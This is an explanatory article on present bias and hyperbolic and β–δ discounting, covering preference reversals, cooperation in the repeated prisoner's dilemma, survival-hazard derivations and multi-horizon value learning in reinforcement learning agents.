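# Present bias and non-exponential discounting in learning agents, and what they do to repeated cooperation

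## Discounting, preference reversals and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it comes. Someone who would rather have 100 dollars today than 100 dollars next year discounts the future, and so does a computer program that values a reward one step away at 99% of the same reward now. Discounting affects cooperation because cooperating usually means giving something up now for a benefit later, when the partner cooperates in return. Two players who meet repeatedly can deter each other from cheating by threatening to stop cooperating, provided each gives future rewards enough weight.

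Most theory about repeated games assumes that the weight a player gives to a future payoff falls by the same proportion with every round of delay. People and animals often behave differently. Their valuations drop steeply over the first short delay and then flatten out, so a player can make a plan and later want to abandon it despite having learned nothing new. Researchers have also built this kind of discounting into learning agents, which are programs that improve their behaviour by trial and error.

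### Exponential, hyperbolic and β–δ weights

A discount function d(t) gives the weight a player now puts on a payoff t rounds away, with d(0) = 1. The player values a stream of payoffs by multiplying each payoff by its weight and adding the results.

Exponential discounting multiplies the weight by the same factor δ, between 0 and 1, each round, so d(t) = δ^t. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, uses the same formula with γ in place of δ.

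Hyperbolic discounting uses d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means a steeper early drop. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, cite decades of experiments in which humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons valued delayed rewards roughly this way, possibly because they were unsure how likely they were to survive to collect them. The discount rate at delay t is the proportional rate at which d falls at that point. For an exponential function it is the constant log(1/δ), while for a hyperbolic one it is k/(1 + kt), which shrinks as t grows.

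Hyperbolas are awkward to calculate with, so economists mostly use a simpler two-parameter form called quasi-hyperbolic or β–δ discounting, which weights successive periods by 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The parameter δ measures long-run patience, and a β below 1 reduces the weight on every later period by the same extra proportion. Phelps and Pollak introduced these weights in 1968 to describe how one generation values the welfare of the next. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) applied them to conflicts within a single person, because they reproduce the main qualitative feature of a hyperbola and are nearly as tractable as an exponential.

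| Rounds away | Exponential (δ = 0.8) | Hyperbolic (k = 1) | β–δ (β = 0.6, δ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.333 | 0.384 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.250 | 0.307 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.200 | 0.246 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.007 |

The ratio between neighbouring rows matters more than the weights. In the exponential column, each weight is 0.8 times the one before. In the β–δ column, the first step multiplies the weight by 0.48 and every later step by 0.8, so all the extra impatience is between now and the next round. The hyperbolic column spreads the extra impatience over several steps, with ratios of 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.8 over the first four. The ratio keeps rising towards 1, so the hyperbolic player gives round 20 about four times as much weight as the exponential player does, despite being less patient over short delays.

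### How a preference reverses

A β–δ player with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.8 chooses between 10 now and 14 next round. The later prize is worth 14 × 0.48 = 6.72, so the player takes the 10. One round earlier, when the 10 is one round away and the 14 is two, the 10 is worth 10 × 0.48 = 4.8 and the 14 is worth 14 × 0.384 = 5.38, so the player prefers to wait. The preference reverses because the 10 becomes immediate, even though the prizes and the player's information stay the same.

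This is present bias, which means that the player gives the current round more weight relative to the next one than it did when both were in the future. The resulting disagreement between a player's plans at different dates is called time inconsistency. With these parameters and an early prize of 10, the player's preference reverses only when the later prize is between 12.5 and about 20.8. Below that range the player never wants to wait, and above it the player always does. The hyperbolic player in the table also reverses its preference between the prizes of 10 and 14, but the prizes must be further away before it prefers to wait. It still prefers the 10 one round ahead (5 against 4.67) and starts to prefer the 14 two rounds ahead (3.5 against 3.33).

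Preferences can also reverse for unpleasant tasks. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. It suggests that virtually everyone asked on February 1 would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most people would be apt to put the work off. With β = 0.6 and no other discounting, the seven hours count as 4.2 in February and the eight hours as 4.8, so a person prefers April 1. On April 1 the seven hours are no longer discounted, so the comparison is 7 against 4.8 and the person prefers to delay.

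An exponential player with δ = 0.8 would wait for the 14 in both of the earlier comparisons, because its discounted value is 11.2 against 10 and, a round earlier, 8.96 against 8. Strotz proved in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956) that exponential discounting is the only kind that avoids preference reversals when a player reapplies the same discount function at each date.

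He considered a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over time. The person's best plan today makes one more unit of consumption worth the same, after discounting, at every date. Later, the person solves the problem again with the remaining stock, discounting from the new present. The new plan matches the rest of the old one only if the discount function declines at the same proportional rate at every delay, which means it is exponential.

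When time is counted in rounds, a player choosing between a payoff s rounds away and one s + 1 rounds away compares the ratio of the earlier payoff to the later one with the discount ratio d(s + 1)/d(s). One round later, the same payoffs are s − 1 and s rounds away, and the discount ratio is d(s)/d(s − 1). If the two discount ratios differ, the player's preference reverses for any pair of payoffs whose ratio lies between them. To rule out every reversal, all the discount ratios must equal a single number δ, and then d(t) = δ^t.

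The result applies to weights that depend on distance from the present. Strotz distinguished these from weights tied to the calendar, which cause no inconsistency. For example, someone may care more about champagne on their birthday than on other days, and that extra weight does not change as the birthday approaches. Strotz thought it irrational to ignore the prospect of abandoning a plan, but not to abandon an earlier plan once it is no longer best.

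### Naive and sophisticated players

How a present-biased player behaves therefore depends on how it expects to behave later. Economists call the player at one date, with that date's preferences, a "self". A sophisticated player foresees that its later selves will also be present-biased. A naive player wrongly expects that they won't be, so it believes it will carry out today's plan. Both kinds of player can have the same β and δ.

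Sophisticated and naive players act differently when they can commit to a future choice in advance. In the earlier example, the player prefers, one round ahead, to wait for the 14. If sophisticated, it knows it will take the 10 when the moment comes, so it would give up as much as 5.38 − 4.8 = 0.58 now to make the 10 unavailable. A naive player expects to wait anyway and would give up nothing. Strotz called the sophisticated player's response precommitment and saw it in Christmas savings clubs and in his own choice to have a nine-month salary spread over twelve months. When no such commitment is available, the sophisticated player can still use what he called consistent planning, choosing the best plan among those it will actually follow.

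A player does not always gain by foreseeing its own present bias. Suppose that the player can also take a prize of 5 one round before the 10 becomes available, and that it may take only one prize. The naive player expects to hold out for the 14, so it values waiting at 5.38 and passes up the 5. A round later it gives in and takes the 10. The sophisticated player foresees that it would give in, values waiting at only 4.8, and takes the 5 at once. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that, in general, when rewards are immediate, sophisticated players act sooner than naive ones and can lose heavily as a result, even when present bias is small. When costs are immediate, the naive player is the one that can lose heavily, because it can keep putting off an unpleasant task, believing each time that it will do it next time.

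Whether the sophisticated player in the example did badly depends on which of its preferences we use to judge it. It chose correctly by the weights it had when it took the 5. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour using long-run patience alone for most such comparisons, and by that standard 10 after one round is worth 8, so the player lost 3 by taking the 5. They also suspected that real people are aware enough of their self-control problems to join savings clubs but still too optimistic about their future willpower.

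### The running game and grim trigger

The standard model of a conflict between immediate gain and lasting cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and receive these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player gets more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. If the players meet only once and care only about these payoffs, both defect and get 0, although both would have got 1 if both had cooperated.

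Repetition without a known last round changes this, because each player can make its later moves depend on what the other did before. The simplest strategy of that kind is grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Suppose the other player follows it and that discounting is exponential. Cooperating in every round is worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

Defecting now yields 2 in this round and 0 in every later round, so cooperation is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2. Equivalently, defection gains 1 today but loses 1 in each later round, and those losses have a present value of δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.8 they are worth 4, which makes cooperation much better, but at δ = 0.4 they are worth only 0.67, less than the immediate gain, so defection is better.

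Players must also be willing to carry out the threat. They are, for any δ, because a player facing permanent defection gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Two grim-trigger players with δ of at least 1/2 are therefore in equilibrium after any history of play, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own strategy. For β–δ players, *Repeated games with present-biased preferences* (Chade, Prokopovych and Smith, 2008) derives a single factor, lower than δ, to use in the first comparison.

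In this calculation, δ can also be the probability that there will be another round, rather than a measure of impatience. Most laboratory experiments use it that way, with the experimenter announcing the probability and ending the game at random. A threshold of 1/2 then means that cooperation can be supported if, after each round, the game is at least as likely to continue as to end. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers on such experiments, covering 2,415 subjects. They wrote the game with a gain g from defecting on a cooperator and a loss ℓ from cooperating with a defector, which makes the threshold g/(1 + g); the game above has g = ℓ = 1. By their seventh repeated game, 49% of subjects cooperated in the first round where the theory allowed cooperation in equilibrium, compared with 14% where it did not.

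So the threshold predicts a real difference, but half the subjects above it still defected. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium at every δ, and a cautious player may doubt which equilibrium the other has in mind. If the other is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect, cooperating does at least as well as defecting in this game only when δ ≥ 2/3. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that this stricter test also left much of the variation unexplained, and that cooperation became common only when it was the better choice even for a player with considerable doubt that the other would cooperate.

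### Training factor, stated choices and play

Researchers infer a person's δ or k from behaviour, but a learning agent's "discount factor" can mean three different quantities. Much confusion comes from switching between them.

One discount factor is the γ in the training objective, which a programmer chooses. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the sum of rewards discounted by γ. Fedus and colleagues note that the size of γ also affects how stable learning is, and that engineers often treat it as a setting to tune. A programmer may therefore have chosen a γ of 0.99 because training worked with it, in which case the value is weak evidence of how much anyone meant the agent to care about the future.

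An agent can also show discounting in its stated choices, meaning its answers when asked whether it would take a smaller amount now or a larger one later. Language models can answer such questions even if they weren't trained with a discount factor. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) fitted hyperbolic discount rates to models' answers. They found a rate k below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for humans, so the models appeared more patient. But the estimates shifted when the models reasoned step by step before answering, which made one with 4 billion parameters more present-biased and one with 8 billion more patient.

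The remaining quantity is the discounting implied by play, meaning the weights that would make an agent's actual moves sensible. Economists have long distinguished what people say they prefer from what their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies that distinction to language models, comparing the principles they state in general terms with their decisions in concrete scenarios. Play in a repeated game gives only rough evidence about discounting. If an agent cooperates with a known grim-trigger player in the game above, we can infer only that its discount factor is at least 1/2. This inference is weaker when the partner's strategy is unknown, because the agent might defect out of distrust or cooperate out of habits learned in training.

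*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents played a repeated donation game under discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. In this game, a player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit another. Most models, especially those designed for extended reasoning, cooperated more when the factor was higher. Because the experimenters set the factor as part of the game, the result is good evidence that these models can take a given horizon into account, but much weaker evidence about any time preference of their own.

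Even for very simple agents, the discount factor used in training, γ, may not be enough to predict when they will cooperate, because their starting estimates and the payoffs can matter as well. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studies programs that keep a running estimate of how much each action is worth. With γ fixed at 0.6 and suitably optimistic starting estimates, two such learners moved from constant defection to a cooperative strategy, and they got there faster when the payoffs favoured cooperation more.

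Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, set γ to zero, so that the training objective counted only the present reward. Their agents played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves, in which cooperating now lowers the present reward and raises the next one. An agent that optimised only the present reward should always defect, but some learned to cooperate with their future selves. In one design, the cause was a second, outer layer of training, which periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth of a group of agents with copies of agents from the best-performing fifth. Agents that had cooperated earlier were scoring higher by the time they were compared, so the outer layer could select for cooperation even though the inner layer's objective ignored future rewards.

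## How uncertainty about survival produces hyperbolic discounting

Hyperbolic discounting can arise even in an agent that does not mind waiting, because a delayed reward may never arrive. The agent may die, someone may break a promise or a relationship may end first. An agent that maximises its expected reward should therefore weight each future reward by the probability of collecting it. Peter Sozou showed in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998) that if the agent is unsure how large the risk is, these weights can follow the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt) exactly. Whether such an agent also reverses its preferences depends on whether it learns from having survived.

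### Averaging over an unknown hazard

The hazard rate λ is the risk per unit of time that something removes the reward before it arrives. If λ is constant and the agent knows it, the probability s(t) of surviving to time t falls at a rate proportional to itself, s′(t) = −λs(t). Since s(0) = 1, the solution is

s(t) = e^(−λt).

This is exponential discounting with δ = e^(−λ). A δ of 0.8, for example, corresponds to a hazard of about 0.22 per round.

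Sozou kept the hazard constant but supposed that the agent does not know its value. The agent starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the values λ might have. An exponential prior has the density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Its mean is k, and it treats low hazards as more likely than high ones. To find the overall chance of surviving to t, the agent averages e^(−λt) over this prior:

d(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−(1/k + t)λ) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

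An example with two possible hazards shows why averaging flattens the discount curve. Suppose an environment is equally likely to be safe, with a 90% chance of surviving each round, or dangerous, with a 30% chance. The chances of surviving one, two and three rounds are then 60%, 45% and 37.8%, so the weight is multiplied by 0.6 in the first round, 0.75 in the second and 0.84 in the third. An agent that survives several rounds is probably in the safe environment, so later rounds are discounted at close to the safe rate. The exponential prior includes hazards down to zero, so the ratio of each hyperbolic weight to the one before it keeps rising towards 1.

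Other priors give different discount curves. Fedus and colleagues derive the curve for a uniform prior, under which every hazard up to some maximum is equally likely. If the maximum is 2k, the mean is again k and the weight is (1 − e^(−2kt))/(2kt). The table compares three agents with the same expected hazard of 1 per round.

| Rounds away | Hazard known to be 1 | Uniform prior, 0 to 2 | Exponential prior, mean 1 |
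|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.432 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.245 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.166 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.050 | 0.091 |

Uncertainty makes the agent more patient at every delay, and far more patient at long ones. By round 10, the uniform prior gives about half the weight that the exponential prior does, because only hazards near zero still matter at such delays and the uniform prior puts half as much probability density there.

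A similar uncertainty produces the β–δ weights. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, considers a person who thinks that a fraction r of promises are worthless and the rest are certain. Every delayed reward then has the same risk r of being worthless, however long the delay, while an immediate reward has no such risk. If the person also discounts exponentially, the weights are 1, (1 − r)δ, (1 − r)δ² and so on, which is β–δ discounting with β = 1 − r.

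All this assumes that people discount a delayed reward because they doubt they will receive it. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* splits Sozou's account into two assumptions that researchers can test on people. The first is that a person's estimated chance of receiving a reward falls hyperbolically with delay. The second is that the person values the reward at its size multiplied by that chance, so a dislike of waiting does not lower its value further.

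### Updating the prior or reapplying it

Surviving to time t is evidence that the hazard λ is low, because survival is more likely when λ is low. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of each λ is proportional to its prior probability times the chance of surviving to t under that λ. This product is proportional to e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) = e^(−(1/k + t)λ), which is another exponential distribution, with mean 1/(1/k + t) = k/(1 + kt).

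The agent's discount function is therefore still hyperbolic, but with a smaller k. If k = 1, the agent initially gives the next round a weight of 1/2. After nine safe rounds its expected hazard is 1/10, and it gives the next round a weight of 1/(1 + 1/10) = 10/11. An agent that reapplies the original prior at every step still gives the next round a weight of 1/2.

In the earlier choice between 10 and, one round later, 14, both agents plan to wait for the 14 when k = 1 and the 10 is still two rounds away. After two safe rounds, the agent that reapplies its prior values the 14 at 14 × 1/2 = 7 and takes the 10. The agent that updates now expects a hazard of 1/3 and gives the next round a weight of 3/4, so it values the 14 at 10.5 and waits as planned.

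The updating agent never reverses such a choice. At time t, it values a reward due at T by the chance of surviving to T given survival to t, which is d(T)/d(t). The divisor d(t) is the same for both prizes, so the 14 is worth 1.05 times as much as the 10 at every date. This is consistent with Strotz's theorem that only exponential discounting avoids reversals, because the theorem concerns agents who reapply the same discount function at each date. Halevy proved a version for uncertain lifetimes, in which an agent that updates by Bayes' rule keeps to its plans if and only if its pure time preference (its impatience apart from any risk) is exponential. This holds however the hazard changes over time, even if the agent does not know the hazard.

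If the environment drew a new hazard every round, reapplying the prior would still be wrong, because each round would carry the same overall survival chance, 1/(1 + k), independently of the others, and the correct weights would be exponential. The original prior is right only when the agent starts afresh, for instance with a new partner. Fedus and colleagues draw one hazard at the start of each episode (a single run of the task), but their learning algorithm, which the next section describes, uses the same hyperbolic weights however long the episode has lasted. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, criticise the algorithm for this and instead compute values from d(T)/d(t), so that the best action can depend on elapsed time.

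The distinction also affects how to interpret experiments on people. Halevy noted that all the studies he knew of measured declining impatience at a single date. Someone who prefers 100 dollars today to 110 in a year, but 110 dollars in eleven years to 100 in ten, could be either kind of agent. To find out which, an experimenter would have to offer the second choice again after ten years, or run the same test with shorter delays.

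Risk can produce true preference reversals if people care about more than expected reward. *A theory of anticipated surprise for understanding risky intertemporal choices* (Chan and Toyoizumi, 2025) assumes a constant hazard that the person knows. The person imagines each moment at which the reward could be lost and values the option less because of the unpleasant surprises this might bring. This produces a discount function close to a hyperbola over a wide range of delays. Because the person already knows the hazard, they learn nothing from surviving that would offset the change in weights as the reward approaches, so their preference can reverse.

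Behaviour can also look present-biased without any time inconsistency. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models borrowers whose discount factor varies randomly from one period to the next. The borrowers plan for each possible value and follow the plan. Lenders still offer them contracts that penalise early consumption, much like the contracts that earlier work explained by naive present bias.

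### When the timing of the reward is uncertain

If updating removes reversals, Sozou's model cannot explain why someone who planned in February to do a task on April 1 puts it off when the day comes. Dasgupta and Maskin made this objection in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005). They pointed out that researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" to mean both being more patient in choices between more distant rewards, which Sozou's model explains, and changing one's mind about the same rewards as they approach, which it does not.

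Dasgupta and Maskin went further and argued that the model predicts the opposite of the tax example. As the weeks pass and Congress does not abolish the tax, the estimated hazard falls, so the person should become more determined to do the work on April 1. This does not hold when a single event would remove both options, because updating then leaves their relative value unchanged, as it did for the 10 and the 14. It can hold when separate events threaten the two options at the same unknown rate, since seeing both survive is stronger evidence that the rate is low.

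Their own explanation keeps the hazard known and makes the timing uncertain. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The blackberries are worth more and will probably ripen later, though either fruit may ripen early. Crows may eat everything first, at a known hazard rate r. If a fruit worth V should ripen at T, and has a probability q per unit of time of ripening before then, its expected value at the start is

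V × [∫₀^T q e^(−rt) dt + (1 − qT) e^(−rT)].

Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and due on day 5, the blackberries are worth 14 and due on day 10, r = 0.1 and q = 0.05. At the start the raspberries are worth 6.5 and the blackberries 7.0, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither has ripened by day 5, the raspberries are worth 10 and the blackberries only 9.3. The bird should have switched shortly before day 3.

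Waiting brings each fruit's expected date closer, which raises both values by the same proportion. It also removes some of the chances of early ripening, which were worth more for the more valuable fruit. Dasgupta and Maskin proved that under these assumptions a preference can switch only once, from the later reward to the earlier one. The same argument applied to costs explains the tax example. The result extends to many other patterns of timing, but not all. If only the raspberries could ripen early during some period, waiting through it would make them less attractive.

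This reversal is not time-inconsistent either, because the bird gains by switching and would not give up anything to prevent it. Inconsistency appears when an animal whose urges evolved for uncertain timing meets a reward with a fixed delay. Dasgupta and Maskin used this idea to interpret experiments from the 1970s, in which pigeons chose between a small early portion of food and a large later one and could change their choice partway through. Many switched from the large portion to the small one, and relatively few switched the other way. Pecking a third key removed the chance to switch. Few pigeons pecked it often at first, but many of those that kept switching to the small portion eventually learned to use it. The explanation fits this pattern, though Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledged that a proper test would examine the choices each species typically faces in nature.

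### Why cooperation is hardest to sustain at the start

In a repeated game, the hazard can be the risk that the relationship ends. Suppose this is the players' only reason to discount, and that both start with an exponential prior of mean 1. Each round they play together lowers their estimate of the hazard, so they become more patient as the relationship lasts.

In the running game, defecting on a cooperator gains 1 immediately. Suppose both players respond to a defection by defecting for two rounds and then cooperating again. The defector loses 1 in each of those rounds, if the relationship lasts that long. The table shows the expected loss for a player who updates and for one who reapplies the original prior.

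| Safe rounds so far | Expected hazard after updating | Weight on next round after updating | Expected loss, prior updated | Expected loss, prior reapplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 1.74 | 0.83 |

The punishment fails to deter defection in the first round, because the loss of 0.83 is less than the gain of 1 from defecting. From the next round on, it deters players who update their prior, but it never deters a player who keeps reapplying the original one. A later section covers how long punishments need to be under hyperbolic weights.

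If punishment is permanent and the prior is exponential, the expected loss from defecting in the first round is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. Grim trigger therefore deters defection from the start, however large k is. Schultheis and colleagues prove the general result for gamma priors, which include the exponential. The weights are then 1/(1 + t/b)^a, and a constant positive reward has infinite value when the shape parameter a is 1 or less and finite value otherwise. The value is infinite only if the prior gives enough probability to relationships that almost never end.

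With a = 2 and b = 1, the prior has a mean hazard of 2 and puts less probability near zero. Future cooperation is then worth only 0.64 in the first round, so even grim trigger fails. After one safe round it is worth 1.58, so these players could defect in the first round and begin cooperating in the second if the game lasts that long. Ordinary impatience can have the same effect. If players with the exponential prior of mean 1 also discount by δ = 0.7, future cooperation is worth 0.72 at first and 1.06 after one safe round.

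Patience need not grow if the relationship becomes riskier with age. Halevy studied this for human mortality. The risk of death rises through adult life, but people also learn from surviving that they may be less frail than they feared. He assumed that a person's hazard equals their unknown frailty times a factor that grows at rate b. If the prior over frailty is exponential, the expected hazard falls over time only when b is less than the average frailty the person expected at birth. The hazard may also depend on what the players do, for instance when someone leaves because a partner defected. More generally, an agent's behaviour can change the risks it faces, which Fedus and colleagues mention as a limit of their model.

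### Repeated games with an uncertain or changing end

*Payoff Control in Repeated Games* (2021) defines a class of games in which the probability of another round, c(t), can change from round to round. The rules state these probabilities, but the class also covers players who share a prior and learn about the hazard only by seeing that the game has continued. With k = 1, these players expect the game to continue with probability 1/2 after the first round, 2/3 after the second and 3/4 after the third, just as they would if the rules had stated those numbers. This equivalence fails if one player has private information about how long the relationship will last.

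Private information matters in a different way in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, where the number of rounds is finite. If everyone knows that number, and knows that everyone else knows it, players defect in every round of any equilibrium. The paper shows that a very small departure from this shared knowledge makes cooperation possible, even when each player knows the number to within one round and usually knows it exactly. These players are unsure what the others know about the end, whereas players in Sozou's setting are unsure about the risk itself, and the number of rounds may be unlimited.

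Laboratory players seem to learn from how long past games lasted, even when they know the probability of another round and so gain no information from those lengths. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2022), in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, reanalysed 103 experimental sessions from Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, in which participants knew this probability. In sessions where more than two thirds of the games in the first third had reached at least the expected median length, people later cooperated in about 46% of opening rounds, compared with 32% in other sessions. The difference was about 10 percentage points after controlling for the continuation probability and how risky it was to cooperate.

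The effect is in the direction that updating about a hazard would produce, but the evidence for that mechanism is weak. Participants met a new partner in each game, so the effect carried over between relationships instead of building up within one. Mengel and colleagues attribute it to reinforcement, arguing that conditional cooperation pays better in long games, so people who happen to play long games early come to favour it.

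## How reinforcement learning agents learn values over many horizons

The most widely used way for an agent to learn what its actions are worth assumes exponential discounting, which is a problem for an agent that discounts hyperbolically. In multi-horizon value learning, the agent instead learns several exponentially discounted values at once, each with its own discount factor, and combines them when it acts. Whether this makes the agent present-biased depends on how it combines the values.

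### Why temporal-difference learning needs a constant factor

A reinforcement learning agent moves through states, which are situations it can tell apart, such as squares in a maze. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent can expect from there on under its policy (its rule for choosing actions). Temporal-difference learning estimates this value without waiting for all the rewards to arrive. After moving from state s to state s′ and collecting a reward r, the agent adjusts its estimate:

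V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), is the gap between the value the agent expected from state s and the value it now has reason to expect after receiving reward r and reaching state s′. The learning rate α sets how far each error moves the estimate. The estimates settle when the errors average zero, so that V(s) equals the expected value of r + γV(s′). This is the Bellman equation, which links each state's value to that of the next state by the single factor γ.

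A single factor of γ is enough because exponential discounting shrinks every reward by the same proportion with each extra step of delay. A reward t steps from s′ is t + 1 steps from s, so its weight is γ^(t+1) instead of γ^t. Multiplying V(s′) by γ therefore discounts all later rewards correctly, whatever their size or timing.

Under hyperbolic discounting, no fixed multiplier converts the value of a state into its value one step earlier. If k = 1, for example, s′ has a hyperbolic value of 1 whether it leads to an immediate reward of 1 or a reward of 3 after two steps. One step earlier, those rewards are worth 1/2 and 3/4, so an agent that has stored only V(s′) = 1 can't tell which value to use.

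Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, simulated an agent that uses the hyperbolic formula in its update. With k = 1, an agent that treats a ten-step wait as one long state discounts the reward once, by a factor of 1/11. If it treats the same wait as ten one-step states, it discounts the reward by 1/2 ten times, which leaves about 1/1000. Splitting the wait into one-step states is enough to make the agent's discounting exponential and very steep.

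### Building a hyperbola from exponentials

The previous section obtained the hyperbola by averaging exponential survival curves over an unknown hazard. Substituting γ = e^(−λ) turns that average over hazards into one over discount factors:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) γ^t dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k−1).

This follows because the integrand is (1/k)γ^(1/k+t−1), which integrates to (1/k)/(1/k + t) from 0 to 1. When k = 1, the weight w(γ) is 1 everywhere, so the hyperbola is the plain average of all the exponential curves. A smaller k shifts the weight towards values of γ closer to 1, which discount the future less. At k = 0.05, for instance, w(γ) is 20γ^19, which is close to zero except near γ = 1.

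Fedus and colleagues carried this identity over from discount weights to values. Let Q_γ(s, a) be the value, discounted by γ, of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Since a value is a sum of rewards times weights, averaging the weights also averages the values:

Q_hyperbolic(s, a) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) Q_γ(s, a) dγ.

Each Q_γ satisfies its own Bellman equation, so ordinary temporal-difference learning can estimate it. The identity holds only if every Q_γ is calculated for the same future behaviour, and the next section discusses which behaviour the agent should assume.

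Nobody can train infinitely many value estimates, so the algorithm uses a finite set. A neural network converts the state into a shared internal description, and a small output layer, called a head, computes Q_γ for each chosen γ. The agent then approximates the integral by a Riemann sum, which adds up the areas of strips under the curve:

Q_hyperbolic(s, a) ≈ Σ (γ_(i+1) − γ_i) w(γ_i) Q_(γ_i)(s, a).

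The agent has a separate value head for each discount factor γ, and it takes the action with the largest weighted sum of the heads' values. Changing the discount function only requires changing the weights. Two heads are enough to reproduce β–δ discounting exactly, by adding β times the value at γ = δ to 1 − β times the value at γ = 0. The value at γ = 0 counts only the immediate reward.

Suppose k = 1 and four heads have discount factors of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, each representing a strip of width 0.25. A reward of 1 two steps away has values of 0, 0.0625, 0.25 and 0.5625 under these heads. Multiplying the sum of these values by the strip width gives 0.25 × 0.875 ≈ 0.219, compared with an exact value of 1/3. The table repeats the calculation for other delays and sets of heads.

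| Steps away | Exact hyperbola | Four even heads | Ten even heads (0 to 0.9) | Four heads at 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.318 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.219 | 0.285 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.141 | 0.203 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.014 | 0.049 | 0.046 |

Every entry for a delayed reward is too low because each strip's height is taken at its left edge, where γ^t is smallest. At a delay of ten steps, four heads with discount factors concentrated near 1 do almost as well as ten evenly spaced ones. Fedus and colleagues also concentrated their heads near 1.

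These errors can change what the agent chooses. With exact hyperbolic values, the agent prefers a reward of 14 in three rounds to a reward of 10 in two, by 3.5 to 3.33. With ten heads at evenly spaced discount factors, the estimated values are 2.84 and 2.85, so it prefers the 10. It starts to prefer the 14 only when both rewards are one round further away.

The number of heads can determine whether an agent cooperates. In the running game against a grim-trigger player, permanent cooperation is worth 1/(1 − γ) to each head and defection is worth 2. The exact hyperbolic value of permanent cooperation is infinite when k = 1, but an agent that averages n heads, with discount factors evenly spaced starting at zero, estimates it as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The estimate is 1.83 with three heads, so the agent defects, and 2.08 with four, so it cooperates.

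### What the hyperbolic agent gained in Pathworld and Atari

Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in 2019 in a small artificial environment called Pathworld. The agent chooses once among several paths, where path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. During training there is no danger, and the agent discounts hyperbolically. In the test the rewards are undiscounted, but the agent may die on the way, at a hidden hazard rate drawn for each episode from an exponential prior with mean k = 0.05. Its learned values should then match the rewards it collects on average.

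The agent's path values closely matched the true values when its k was correct, with a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 or more for agents with a single discount factor. The agent with a single factor of 0.975 picked the best path but misjudged the values of the others. By the formulas, it overvalues a 16-step path, at 2.67 instead of 2.22, and would undervalue a 100-step path, at 0.80 instead of 1.67. It would therefore choose badly only if the available paths changed.

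The hyperbolic agent's advantage depended on knowing the hazard distribution. Doubling the agent's k raised the error to 0.493, and halving it raised the error to 0.814, which was worse than the error of the best single discount factor. When the true hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, against 0.266 for a single discount factor of 0.975. A poorly chosen factor of 0.99 did far worse, with an error of 4.029. Hyperbolic values therefore gave some protection against a poor choice of γ, but little improvement over a good one.

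The second test used Atari 2600 video games, a standard benchmark at the time. Fedus and colleagues added the heads to Rainbow, then one of the strongest agents that learn by estimating values, and had it act on the hyperbolic sum. The modified agent beat plain Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly selected games, with three training runs per game.

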